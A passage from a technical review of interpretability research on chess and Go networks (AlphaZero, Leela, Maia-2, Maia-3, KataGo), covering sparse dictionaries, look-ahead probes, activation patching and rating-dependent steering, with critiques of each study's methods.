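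From any position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to others that have lower values or fewer visits. The team took the network's activations for the positions in a preferred line and in a worse one, and looked for a direction $v$ that separates them:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T .$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every depth, and the L1 norm keeps the number of neurons in $v$ small. The zero vector satisfies every constraint as printed and has an L1 norm of zero, so a working version needs a margin, such as a difference of at least 1.

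With that margin, suppose that the layer has two neurons and that the preferred line differs from a worse one by (1, 3). The solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1/3), which uses only the second neuron. Now suppose the preferred line also differs from another worse line by (1, −3). The second neuron's difference has opposite signs in the two comparisons, so the solution becomes (1, 0). Schut and colleagues contrast the preferred line with several worse ones for this reason, including some that branch off a few moves later. They reverse the inequality for plans that prevent something, and drop pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, where the choice may have been arbitrary.

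These vectors are sparse because they use few neurons, but they do not form a dictionary. Each comes from a separate optimisation problem, and together they do not have to add up to the network's activations, so the method cannot measure how much of a layer consists of planning concepts.

The search for new concepts covered the last layer in the shared body of the network and one layer in the policy head. In both layers, activations from AlphaZero's own games span more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in the shared layer). The positions came from games where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

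Most candidate vectors failed one of two filters. The first tests whether another network can learn from the concept. For each vector, the team collected positions that satisfy its constraints and took an early checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept if the student learned more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

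The second filter compares how well $v$ can be rebuilt from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from directions typical of human games. A concept counts as new if AlphaZero's directions rebuild it better for every number of directions tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The students trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. So the examples seem to be good training material in general, and the gain is not specific to one concept.

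Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then attempted new ones. Together they matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and on 24 of 51 afterward. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

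In one puzzle, such a plan reaches several moves ahead. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 to provoke the pawn move h6 before retreating to e3. Five moves into the line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

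No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the experiment lacks the control used with the student networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, and that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

A more basic limitation for identifying plans is that the activations $z_t$ come from running the network on positions that the search has already reached. If $v$ is strong after the queen sacrifice, the network may be responding to that position. This still helps explain AlphaZero as a complete engine, because the engine visits those positions. A plan feature in a single pass would have to be present in the activations for the position where the search starts.

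### Poupart's contrastive autoencoder

Poupart turned the idea into a sparse autoencoder for Leela, in this case for a convolutional network and not one of the transformers. The dictionary reads two activation vectors at once, one from a root position $s_0$ and one from a position $t$ moves later:

$$h^{+} = [\,h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{+})\,], \qquad h^{-} = [\,h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{-})\,].$$

The plus sign marks a position from a better line, and the minus sign one from a worse line. The lines are chosen without tree search. Each move gets a score that combines the network's value after the move, its estimate of the moves remaining and its policy probability. The better line follows this score, and the worse lines come from the other moves. Poupart tried several weightings in matches against the plain policy, and even the best did slightly worse than the policy on average. "Better" therefore means better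 according to the network's raw outputs, which may be wrong in the positions where planning matters. The lines start from 200,000 positions from games between chess engines, plus 20,000 for testing.

The feature activations fall into two groups, $f = [c;\, d]$. The $c$-features should describe what the two lines share, namely the root, and the $d$-features should describe how they differ. A contrastive term, added to the ordinary autoencoder loss, enforces the division:

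$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1 \,\big].$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. If the $c$-features are (1, 0) for the better line and (0.8, 0) for the worse one, they add 0.2 to the penalty. If the $d$-features are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0.5), only the third is active in both lines, and it adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Training can lower this total by making the $c$-features equal and by switching the third $d$-feature off in one of the lines.

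This term alone does not tie any $d$-feature to good play, because a feature may be active in the better line of one pair and in the worse line of the next. Poupart therefore trained a linear classifier $\mathcal{P}$ on the $d$-features along with the dictionary, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pm} = \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log \mathcal{P}(d^+) - \log\big(1 - \mathcal{P}(d^-)\big) \big].$$

One more term makes the $c$-features reconstruct the root position by themselves. The dictionary has 2,048 features, with 73 active on average, and explains 81% of the variance in 256-dimensional vectors.

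As with AlphaZero, half of the input describes a position from later in the line. A $d$-feature can therefore separate two lines just because a rook is missing in one of them. The training does not require the network to have represented that loss at the root.

To check the dictionary, Poupart trained a linear probe on unseen examples to tell the better lines from the worse ones.

| Features | Active under 0.1% of the time | Active over 10% of the time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
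|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (shared) | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| $d$ (differentiating) | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

These results are weak. If the two kinds of line are equally common, as the pairing suggests, the probe's accuracy is about 54% with the $c$-features, 57% with the $d$-features and 58% with both. Labelling every line "better" would give an F1 of 0.667, above all three scores, but an accuracy of only 50%. The $d$-features do little better than guessing even though one of their training losses rewarded this distinction.

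The paper's text also contradicts its table. According to the text, the probe does better with the $c$-features, but in the table the $d$-features score higher on all three measures. If the table is right, the division into two groups worked to a small extent, because features that describe only the root cannot identify the better line. If the text is right, the division failed, because the information about good play ended up in the wrong group. The difference between the groups is small in either case.

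Some features are plainly unwanted. One is linked mainly to the square a1. Another activates on almost every square in one line but not in a position from outside that line, so it works as a look-up entry for the line. Poupart found that the $c$-features in particular had overfitted to certain lines.

The paper interprets two hand-picked features in detail. The first seems to concern the safety of pieces, including the king, and of the squares on the king's way to shelter. The second seems to mark targets for a rook, such as a square from which it could give check or a knight it could capture. Both descriptions fit threat features, because a rule could detect these facts from the current board.

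A later workshop poster by Poupart adds a causal test on Lichess puzzles. The test replaces the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, ablates one feature at a time, and measures the change in explained variance and in the model's perplexity. Perplexity rises as the model gives the right move less probability, from 2 at 50% to 4 at 25%. Ablating features from the contrastive dictionary had a larger effect on perplexity, while ablating features from an ordinary autoencoder had a larger effect on explained variance.

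The poster calls the effect on perplexity "planning impact", which is too strong a term because ablating a feature for an attacked queen would also make puzzles harder to solve, with no plan involved. It would be useful to repeat the ablations in positions where the best move is an obvious recapture. If ablating the contrastive features had as large an effect there, they would be features for choosing moves in general. The poster's stated limitations include poor generalisation of the autoencoders, shallow interpretation of the features and shallow analysis of their relevance.

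### Look-ahead without a dictionary

Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem of later positions by giving Leela only the starting position of each puzzle. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which a much weaker network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to find the opponent's reply easily. The continuation is close to forced in the remaining 22,500 puzzles, so researchers can look for one specific line of play.

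The first evidence is the patching result described earlier, in which disturbing the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the rook puzzle) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Which squares matter also depends on the layer. The square where the two boards differ is the most important in early layers, the landing square of the second move becomes important in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first move dominates in the last layers.

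The team then found an attention head that carries information between those squares. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In the rook puzzle, the relevant weight brings information from h4 to g6. The corresponding weight is the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8% of all the puzzles. Setting it to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together has a much smaller effect.

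Another ablation gives more direct evidence about expected positions. Leela has attention heads whose patterns resemble the moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. If the player's second move is a rook move, the rook heads could work out its consequences from the new square. The team cut the flow of information out of that square in the heads for the kind of piece making the second move, but left the link to the piece's present square intact. In 60% of the longer puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Making the cut in the heads for other pieces, or cutting the flow out of a random square, had little effect. Current threats alone can't easily explain the result, because the piece is not yet on the new square in the input.

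The last part is a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the landing square $t_1$ of the first move, it scores every square $y$ as the landing square $t_3$ of the player's second move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big( h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c \big),$$

where $h_y$ is the activation vector on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. A stricter baseline would give the probe a list of the checks and captures available on the board, to see how often those alone reveal the second move.

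Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions, measured their effect on the value head's log odds of winning, and found the same overall pattern. Ablating L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. A head in layer 14 was also very important for the value, although it had not stood out in the policy results. Leela's look-ahead therefore affects its evaluation of these puzzles as well as its choice of move.

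The choice of puzzles limits how far the results generalize. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest. The study also follows only one line of play and does not describe the algorithm step by step.

### Longer and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The rook puzzle has the pattern 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. Head L12H12 matters most for this pattern. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head has a strong effect.

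The network's look-ahead extends further. In most groups of longer puzzles, patching the landing square of the player's third move has some effect. The effect is strong for the pattern 11223 and barely visible for 11233. For the fourth move the effect is small, and a probe on the network predicts the move's square only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz describes this as looking seven moves ahead, counting the moves of both sides.

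L12H12 responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the line. In 11223, where the second exchange also matches the pattern, the head mainly carries information from the third move's square rather than the second's. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in mate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. Both a look-ahead step that the network can reuse at any depth and a detector for one common pattern, a sacrifice followed by an attack elsewhere, would behave this way. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

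Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions, which included a probability of at least 30% for each of two first moves. Disturbing the square of the second move in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Two competing plans should interact in this way, but each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles.

### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

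A network may represent a plan and then play a different move. Leela does this in the "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 such puzzles, using the same network as Jenner and colleagues. The landing square of the player's second move was again unusually important in the middle layers. A probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

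L12H12 also still contributed in the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, removing its one weight between the two landing squares had a larger effect than removing all its other weights. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that weight cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In some of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, and patching confirmed that look-ahead was present. Removing the weight displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of those cases.

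Steering against the network's bias toward safe play recovered most of the forgotten puzzles, so the failure seems to occur after the look-ahead. A dictionary feature that represents a plan may therefore have little influence on the final move. An ablation study could miss such a feature if it records only the final policy, so it would also have to measure the move's rank in earlier layers.

### What a dictionary would have to show

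To identify the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela, a dictionary trained on the same network would need a feature that is active on h4 when the input is only the starting position of the rook puzzle. The feature would also have to track the expected move, so it should be weak in positions where the rook can reach h4 but the network's top choice is a different continuation. A feature that represents only which squares the rook can reach would fail this test.

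It would also have to account for the patching result. A dictionary splits the vector $x$ on h4 into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error. Instead of replacing the whole vector with the one from the altered board, $x'$, one can replace only the part that the features describe:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}).$$

If the full replacement lowers the log odds by 1.88 and this one lowers them by 1.5, the features account for roughly 80% of the effect. If this one lowers them by only 0.3, most of the look-ahead information is in the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Ablating features one at a time could then show whether the effect comes from a few plan features or from hundreds of unrelated ones.

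Low-rank sparse attention could then trace the path from h4 to g6. A feature on g6 in layer 12 that draws mainly on h4 would describe what L12H12 carries, which the attention weight alone cannot show. The most demanding test would be to insert the plan feature for a different second move and check whether the network switches to the first move that prepares it. There is no obvious reason a pattern detector would pass this test, though it could pass some of the others.

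No dictionary has met these conditions. Poupart's features come partly from later positions, and their labels describe threats. The reasoning pathways that Lin and colleagues built for BT4 come closer because they use only the current position. One pathway covers a knight sacrifice that forces mate with a rook, but no one has tested by intervention whether its features depend on the position after the sacrifice. BT4 is also a different network from the one with L12H12. Transcoders and sparse attention modules already exist for BT4, so the missing step is to repeat the puzzle experiments on it and compare the squares and layers that matter with the features active there.

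## Can dictionary features explain why a network imitates weak or strong players?

Dictionary features only partly explain why a network imitates weak or strong players. When Maia-2 imitates weak players, amplifying the features tied to a chess concept makes it find the best move more often. No experiment has yet shown that a low rating setting works by weakening those features, or that weakening them makes the network repeat a weak player's mistakes. Many features in Maia-3's dictionary are readable, but the evidence about them comes only from the positions where they are active.

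The Maia networks suit this question because they use the same weights to imitate players at every level. If only the rating changes for the same position, any difference in the network's activations must come from the rating.

### How a rating changes Maia-2's move

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, describe a network with two stages. A convolutional network first turns the board into eight maps, and each map becomes one token. A Maia-2 token therefore does not stand for a square, as it does in Leela's transformer. Two transformer blocks then process the eight tokens, and only these blocks receive the ratings. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. It adds these vectors to the attention queries, which determine what each token draws from the others:

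$$Q^{*} = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W .$$

Here $e_a$ is the vector for the player to move and $e_o$ the one for the opponent, $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The policy head is the same for every rating.

Changing the rating of the player to move changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating does so in up to 6%. In about 22% of positions, which Tang and colleagues call transitional, the prediction switches from a worse move to the best one at some rating and remains the best move at all higher ratings.

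*Playing Dumb*, a November 2026 study of Maia-2, collected 1.15 million transitional positions in which the model blunders at its lowest rating setting. A blunder is a move that reduces winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. These positions show the effect of rating most clearly, so the results may not apply to subtler differences between weak and strong play.

### Do the weak settings lose chess concepts?

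The team wrote programs to check 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The others cover king and queen safety, forks, pins, and structural facts such as control of an open file. In 93.6% of the positions, the strong setting's move deals with at least one concept that the weak setting's move does not. For example, the weak setting may neither move nor defend a threatened knight.

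Probe accuracy barely changed with the rating setting, though it should fall at lower ratings if the weak settings blunder because the network no longer represents the threat. The team trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and rating on the average of the eight tokens, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would score 50%. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For the average concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest.

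Some of this stability follows from Maia-2's architecture. The convolutional stage gives the same output at every rating, and each transformer block adds to that output without erasing it. A probe can therefore read a concept from the part of the activations that does not depend on the rating. Probes on the tokens that enter the two blocks would show how much of the 96% was already present before the blocks.

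Tang and colleagues had also found that probe accuracy for simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the queen, stayed about the same across rating settings. But their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of middlegame positions became more accurate as the rating setting rose. A weak setting may therefore represent facts about the current board as well as a strong one does, but represent who stands better less accurately. All 172 concepts in *Playing Dumb* are facts about the current board, and none are plans that take several moves. Similar probe accuracy on these concepts does not rule out that weak settings lose something else they need to find the best move.

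### Recovering the stronger move

The team tried two methods of getting better moves out of Maia-2's weak settings. The first was to retrain only the policy head, a linear map from 1,024 numbers to a score for each move, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate head for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the move Maia-2 plays at its highest setting as the target. The second method was to amplify dictionary features. The table gives the percentage of held-out positions in which the network chose the best move.

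| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Policy head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

In the lowest band, retraining the policy head closes about 91% of the gap to the 89.4% that the unchanged network reaches in the highest band shown, while amplifying concept features closes about 38%. The retrained heads do not depend much on training with weak-setting activations, since heads trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

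The choice of positions may make the retrained heads look better than they are. A position counts for a concept only if the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is that an enemy piece on d5 has more attackers than defenders, the best move must capture that piece, so a head could do well by favouring captures on d5 without judging whether they are good. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained heads did worse on average than the original in every band except the lowest. The team reads this as evidence that each head has specialised in its concept, but a fixed preference for certain squares would produce the same pattern. A stricter test would include positions where the capture on d5 is available but the best move is elsewhere.

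### How the steering worked

The team trained one sparse autoencoder for each of Maia-2's two blocks, on the output of the block's feed-forward layer before it joins the residual stream. They averaged that output over the eight tokens, so each position gives a single vector of 1,024 numbers and each feature a single activation for the whole board. The encoder is a JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The loss penalises the number of active features directly:

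$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0 .$$

The team tried dictionaries from 1 to 16 times as wide as the vector and chose the widest, with 16,384 features. They compared dictionaries by scoring the best single feature for each labelled concept, which, like coverage, favours wide dictionaries.

To match features to a concept, the team ran Maia-2 at its middle rating on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. They then scored each feature by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with the concept than in a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

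Steering multiplied the activations of the $k$ best features by a factor $\alpha$. The team replaced the second block's feed-forward output with the decoded result, after checking that reconstruction alone barely changes the network's moves and win-rate predictions. For each concept and each rating except the highest, they tried every combination of $k$ = 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 with $\alpha$ = 2, 5, 10 or 20, and kept the one that produced the best move most often on training positions.

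The second block's feed-forward layer is the last one before the policy head. Leaving aside the normalisation between them, the effect of steering on the move scores is therefore simple:

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} \approx W_{\pi} \sum_{j \in S} (\alpha - 1)\, f_j\, d_j ,$$

where $W_\pi$ is the policy head's matrix, $S$ the set of steered features, $f_j$ a feature's activation and $d_j$ its direction. Suppose that a feature for a weakly defended piece on d5 has an activation of 0.5, and that one unit of its direction adds 0.4 to the score of the capture Nxd5. With $\alpha = 10$, steering adds 9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.8 to that score, which multiplies the odds of the capture against any unaffected move by about 6.

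### Represented but underweighted?

*Playing Dumb* concludes from these results that the network still represents the threat at weak settings but gives it too little weight when choosing a move. The probes detect the threat at those settings, and amplifying the features for the threat, or passing the same activations through a different policy head, produces a move that deals with it.

The steering results fit this account. At ratings too low for Maia-2 to normally find the best move, steering cut the share of moves that ignored the concept from 93.7% to 48.6%, and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 32.1%. The gains hold on positions the team did not use for tuning. But the tuning rewarded any amplification that led to the best move, whether or not it reversed the rating's effect.

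The comparison with random features is a weak control because most features of a sparse dictionary are inactive in any one position, and multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero. Amplifying at most 20 random features out of 16,384 must often have changed almost nothing, while the concept features were chosen because they are active when the concept is present. The 16.3% figure is therefore little evidence of what an equally large but unrelated change would do. A fairer control would amplify features for a different concept that are just as active in the same position.

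Steering also does not show where the loss occurs. Ratings enter Maia-2 through the attention queries, but steering acts after all the attention steps, so a boost there could make up for a loss anywhere earlier. The team accepts this and says its results do not establish reduced weight as the only mechanism.

Steering also raised probe accuracy by 0.86 percentage points on average, which the team considers practically no change. However, probe accuracy measures whether a concept can be read from the activations, and is a poor measure of how strong its signal is. A low rating might halve the activation of every threat feature while a probe still classified nearly all positions correctly. Comparing a dictionary feature's activation on the same board at different ratings would test this directly, but *Playing Dumb* does not report this comparison.

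An explanation also has to account for the network's particular mistakes, not just how often it finds the best move. At a low rating, Maia-2 plays a particular bad move, often one that tempts human beginners. To explain the imitation, one would have to reduce the right features at a high rating and get that same bad move. The results also concern only the moves Maia-2 chose, which Stockfish evaluated. The team did not measure how steering changes the output of Maia-2's own value head.

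### A dictionary tied to squares in Maia-3

Maia-3 receives the players' ratings earlier than Maia-2 does. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and Monroe and colleagues attach a vector for each player's rating to every token before the first layer, so the ratings can affect every later computation.

Their cross-layer transcoder covers the feed-forward layers of the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers, in an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. They chose these two because of limited computing power and because early tests suggested that the most interpretable features were there. Features read from the fourth layer help to predict the feed-forward outputs of both layers, and features read from the fifth predict only its own:

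$$\hat{y}_4 = D_{44}f_4 + b_{44}, \qquad \hat{y}_5 = D_{45}f_4 + D_{55}f_5 + b_5 ,$$

where $f_4$ and $f_5$ are the feature activations, each $D$ is a decoder matrix and each $b$ an offset. One feature can thus account for an effect that appears in both layers, where separate transcoders might need a feature in each.

The dictionary has 8,192 features and a reconstruction error of 1.6%. Monroe and colleagues rescaled the vectors before training, so it probably reproduces about 98% of their variance, far above the 60% minimum for the dictionaries on Leela's BT4. They also report a sparsity of 0.90. If that means 90% of the features are inactive on a typical square, about 800 are active, compared with 30 in BT4's dictionaries. The error may therefore be low largely because the code is much less sparse.

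In captions for 38 of the 40 sampled features (the first 20 of each layer), Monroe and colleagues mark six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable. The readable ones include:

- a square from which the player's knight could give check;
- an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank;
- an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends;
- a square from which a pawn could attack an enemy bishop.

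A few labels combine unrelated conditions. For example, one feature is active when a rook is in the corner or when a centre pawn can move.

Tying activations to squares makes features easier to interpret. Suppose a feature is active in a position with three knights under attack. Maia-2's dictionary gives the feature one value for the whole board, so a reader has to compare many positions to work out whether any knight matters, and which. In Maia-3, the active square points to the knight. A single feature can also cover the same situation anywhere on the board, where a whole-board dictionary may need a separate feature for each square. However, the active square does not always show what caused the activation, because attention may have brought information there from other squares.

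Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary. They did not ablate or steer any feature, measure how often the labels are right, or compare activations across ratings. So it is unknown whether the back-rank feature, for example, activates more weakly at a rating of 800, or activates just as strongly but has less effect on the move.

Work on one of Maia-3's attention heads shows why a plausible label still needs causal tests. In *Fork around and find out part 2* (2026), Litman studied how the 5-million-parameter version, at a high rating setting, scores knight forks that attack the king and queen at once. Removing one head in the sixth layer lowered the score of such a fork by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. The head looked like a fork detector. But in *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), Litman found that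 removing it had almost no effect on pawn forks and raised the scores of pointless knight moves by 0.78, which means the head normally lowers those scores. Litman now describes it as a check on knight moves in general. A reader who saw only the forks, as in a list of most activating positions, would have had no reason to doubt the first label.

### Higher ratings rely on deeper attention layers

A later experiment followed the effect of the rating through the whole network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 and set its rating input to every hundred from 700 to 2500. At each setting, he removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the score of a given move changed. He then computed the average depth of these effects:

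$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the sum of the absolute changes from removing each head in layer $\ell$, and layers are numbered from 0 to 7. If layer 2 has a total effect of 3 and layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average depth is 3. If layer 6's effect then grows to 3, the average depth rises to 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

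The average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks from the lowest rating to the highest, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps. More than half of the increase for knight forks came between ratings of 700 and 1100. Much as in the numerical example, the average rose because two heads in the sixth and eighth layers became four to eight times more influential, ending with 30% of the total effect on knight forks, while one head in the third layer kept a roughly constant effect.

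The result surprised Litman, who had predicted in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* (2026) that tactics would appear in earlier layers as the rating rose. The network's growing confidence in a move does not seem to explain why the move's effects shift deeper, because the average depth also rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for outright blunders, which became less likely at higher ratings. The score of a fork also approached its final value later in the network at higher ratings, and this measurement involves no ablation.

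This shift cannot by itself explain weak play. The main figures come from positions where the fork is Maia-3's first choice at every rating, so the computation changes while the move stays the same. The shift also makes it risky to apply the conclusion about Maia-2 to Maia-3. If the deeper heads contribute little at low ratings, the network may be computing less about the position, not just giving less weight to what it has computed. Removing heads cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures how much a head contributes to the move, not what information the head carries.

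Dictionary features could help to distinguish them, but the existing transcoder covers only two feed-forward layers, both before the two heads that grow most. Litman also could not get its weights when he wrote about the smaller network in July. A sparse substitute for the attention layers, like the one for BT4, would be more useful. With it, one could run the same position at ratings of 800 and 2400 and swap the activations of selected features between the two runs. If copying a few threat features from the 800 run into the 2400 run produced the blunder played at 800, those features would explain at least that mistake.

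## What has been learned about features inside Go networks?

No published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder or similar dictionary on a strong Go network, although Lin and colleagues have produced a sparse decomposition of Leela's chess transformer. When Sandmann and colleagues reviewed interpretability work on game-playing networks in 2025, the only Go study they cited was *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023), which examines Leela Zero, an open-source replica of AlphaGo Zero. Studies using other methods have found one channel in Leela Zero that accounts for most of its evaluation of a common tactic, and have split KataGo's value into contributions from sets of stones. Nobody has yet explained KataGo's best-known weakness, which is that it misevaluates groups that form a ring.

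### Why Go concepts are hard to label

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A move that leaves an enemy group with a single liberty is an atari. An eye is an empty space that one colour surrounds, and a group with two eyes is alive because the opponent cannot fill both.

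Karvonen and colleagues could score chess dictionaries automatically because a program can check roughly 900 facts about a chess position. A program can also list every stone on a Go board, but a stone's significance depends mostly on the group it belongs to, and groups have no fixed size or shape. A feature for "short of liberties" would have to cover both two stones in a corner and a chain of thirty that winds across the board.

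Programs also lack a fast, exact test for whether a group will live. A simple algorithm can find "pass-alive" groups, which are safe even if their owner never moves again. But most groups that players call alive are not yet pass-alive. Their owner could still make two eyes if attacked, and a program can only establish that by working through the attack.

In a comment under Du's post, David Wu, who wrote KataGo, points out that strong players count the moves needed to capture a group, which can differ from its number of liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must make a connecting move before filling the other. The capture then takes three moves, so the group has three "fighting liberties". A group's number of fighting liberties can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting.

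KataGo's input includes some easily computed facts, such as which stones have one, two or three liberties and which areas are pass-alive (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). A KataGo feature for one of these facts might only copy the input, much as Leela's first-layer features copy the piece on each square.

Human commentary is another source of labels. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 9,524 annotated games and trained probes on two Go networks, one that imitates human players and one that learned by self-play. They wrote rules to identify four patterns, such as a wall (four stones of one colour in a row), but considered writing such rules "essentially impossible" for many concepts. For 30 common Go terms, they instead labelled each position by whether its comment contained the term. The probes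 had an average AUC of 0.96 and 0.98 on the patterns in the two networks, but only 0.68 and 0.70 on the terms.

Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to noise in the comments. The self-play network's score for "atari" was only 0.73, although a program can detect atari without error. Commentators often don't mention an atari that the players can see for themselves.

A search can supply labels too. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, studied whether an atari is sente, meaning the opponent has to answer it locally. They could detect atari by rule, but to judge sente they ran KataGo's search with 1,000 visits for each candidate move. In 1,000 pairs of positions, shifting one stone turned a good atari into a move that was no longer an atari, and the move's average win rate fell from 48.0% to 4.6%. In 500 other positions, the atari was real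 but the opponent did better by giving up the stones, and the win rate was 3.8%.

Chen and colleagues used these positions to test a Go language model. It recognised the change from atari to no atari in only 14.6% of the pairs, and its accuracy at recognising atari fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more. The pairs would also be a good test for a dictionary, since an atari feature should switch off when the stone moves. Labels from KataGo's search are less reliable because they may be wrong for the ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges.

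### KataGo's value as a sum over sets of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, avoid labels by measuring how KataGo's value changes when they remove stones from the board. They express the value as the log odds of a win for White, $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In each position they pick five stones of each colour, leave all the others in place, and run the network on all 1,024 boards they can make by keeping or removing each of the ten.

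Their method splits the value into two parts, $v = v_{\text{and}} + v_{\text{or}}$. An AND interaction takes effect only when every stone of a set $S$ is on the board:

$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T),$$

where $v_{\text{and}}(T)$ is the first part's value when only the stones in $T$ remain of the ten. Suppose there are just two stones, and the value is 0 with neither, 1 with A, 2 with B and 5 with both. If the AND part accounts for all of it, the interaction of A and B is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. A contributes 1 by itself and B contributes 2, and the three effects add up to 5.

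An OR interaction takes effect as soon as any stone of the set is present:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T),$$

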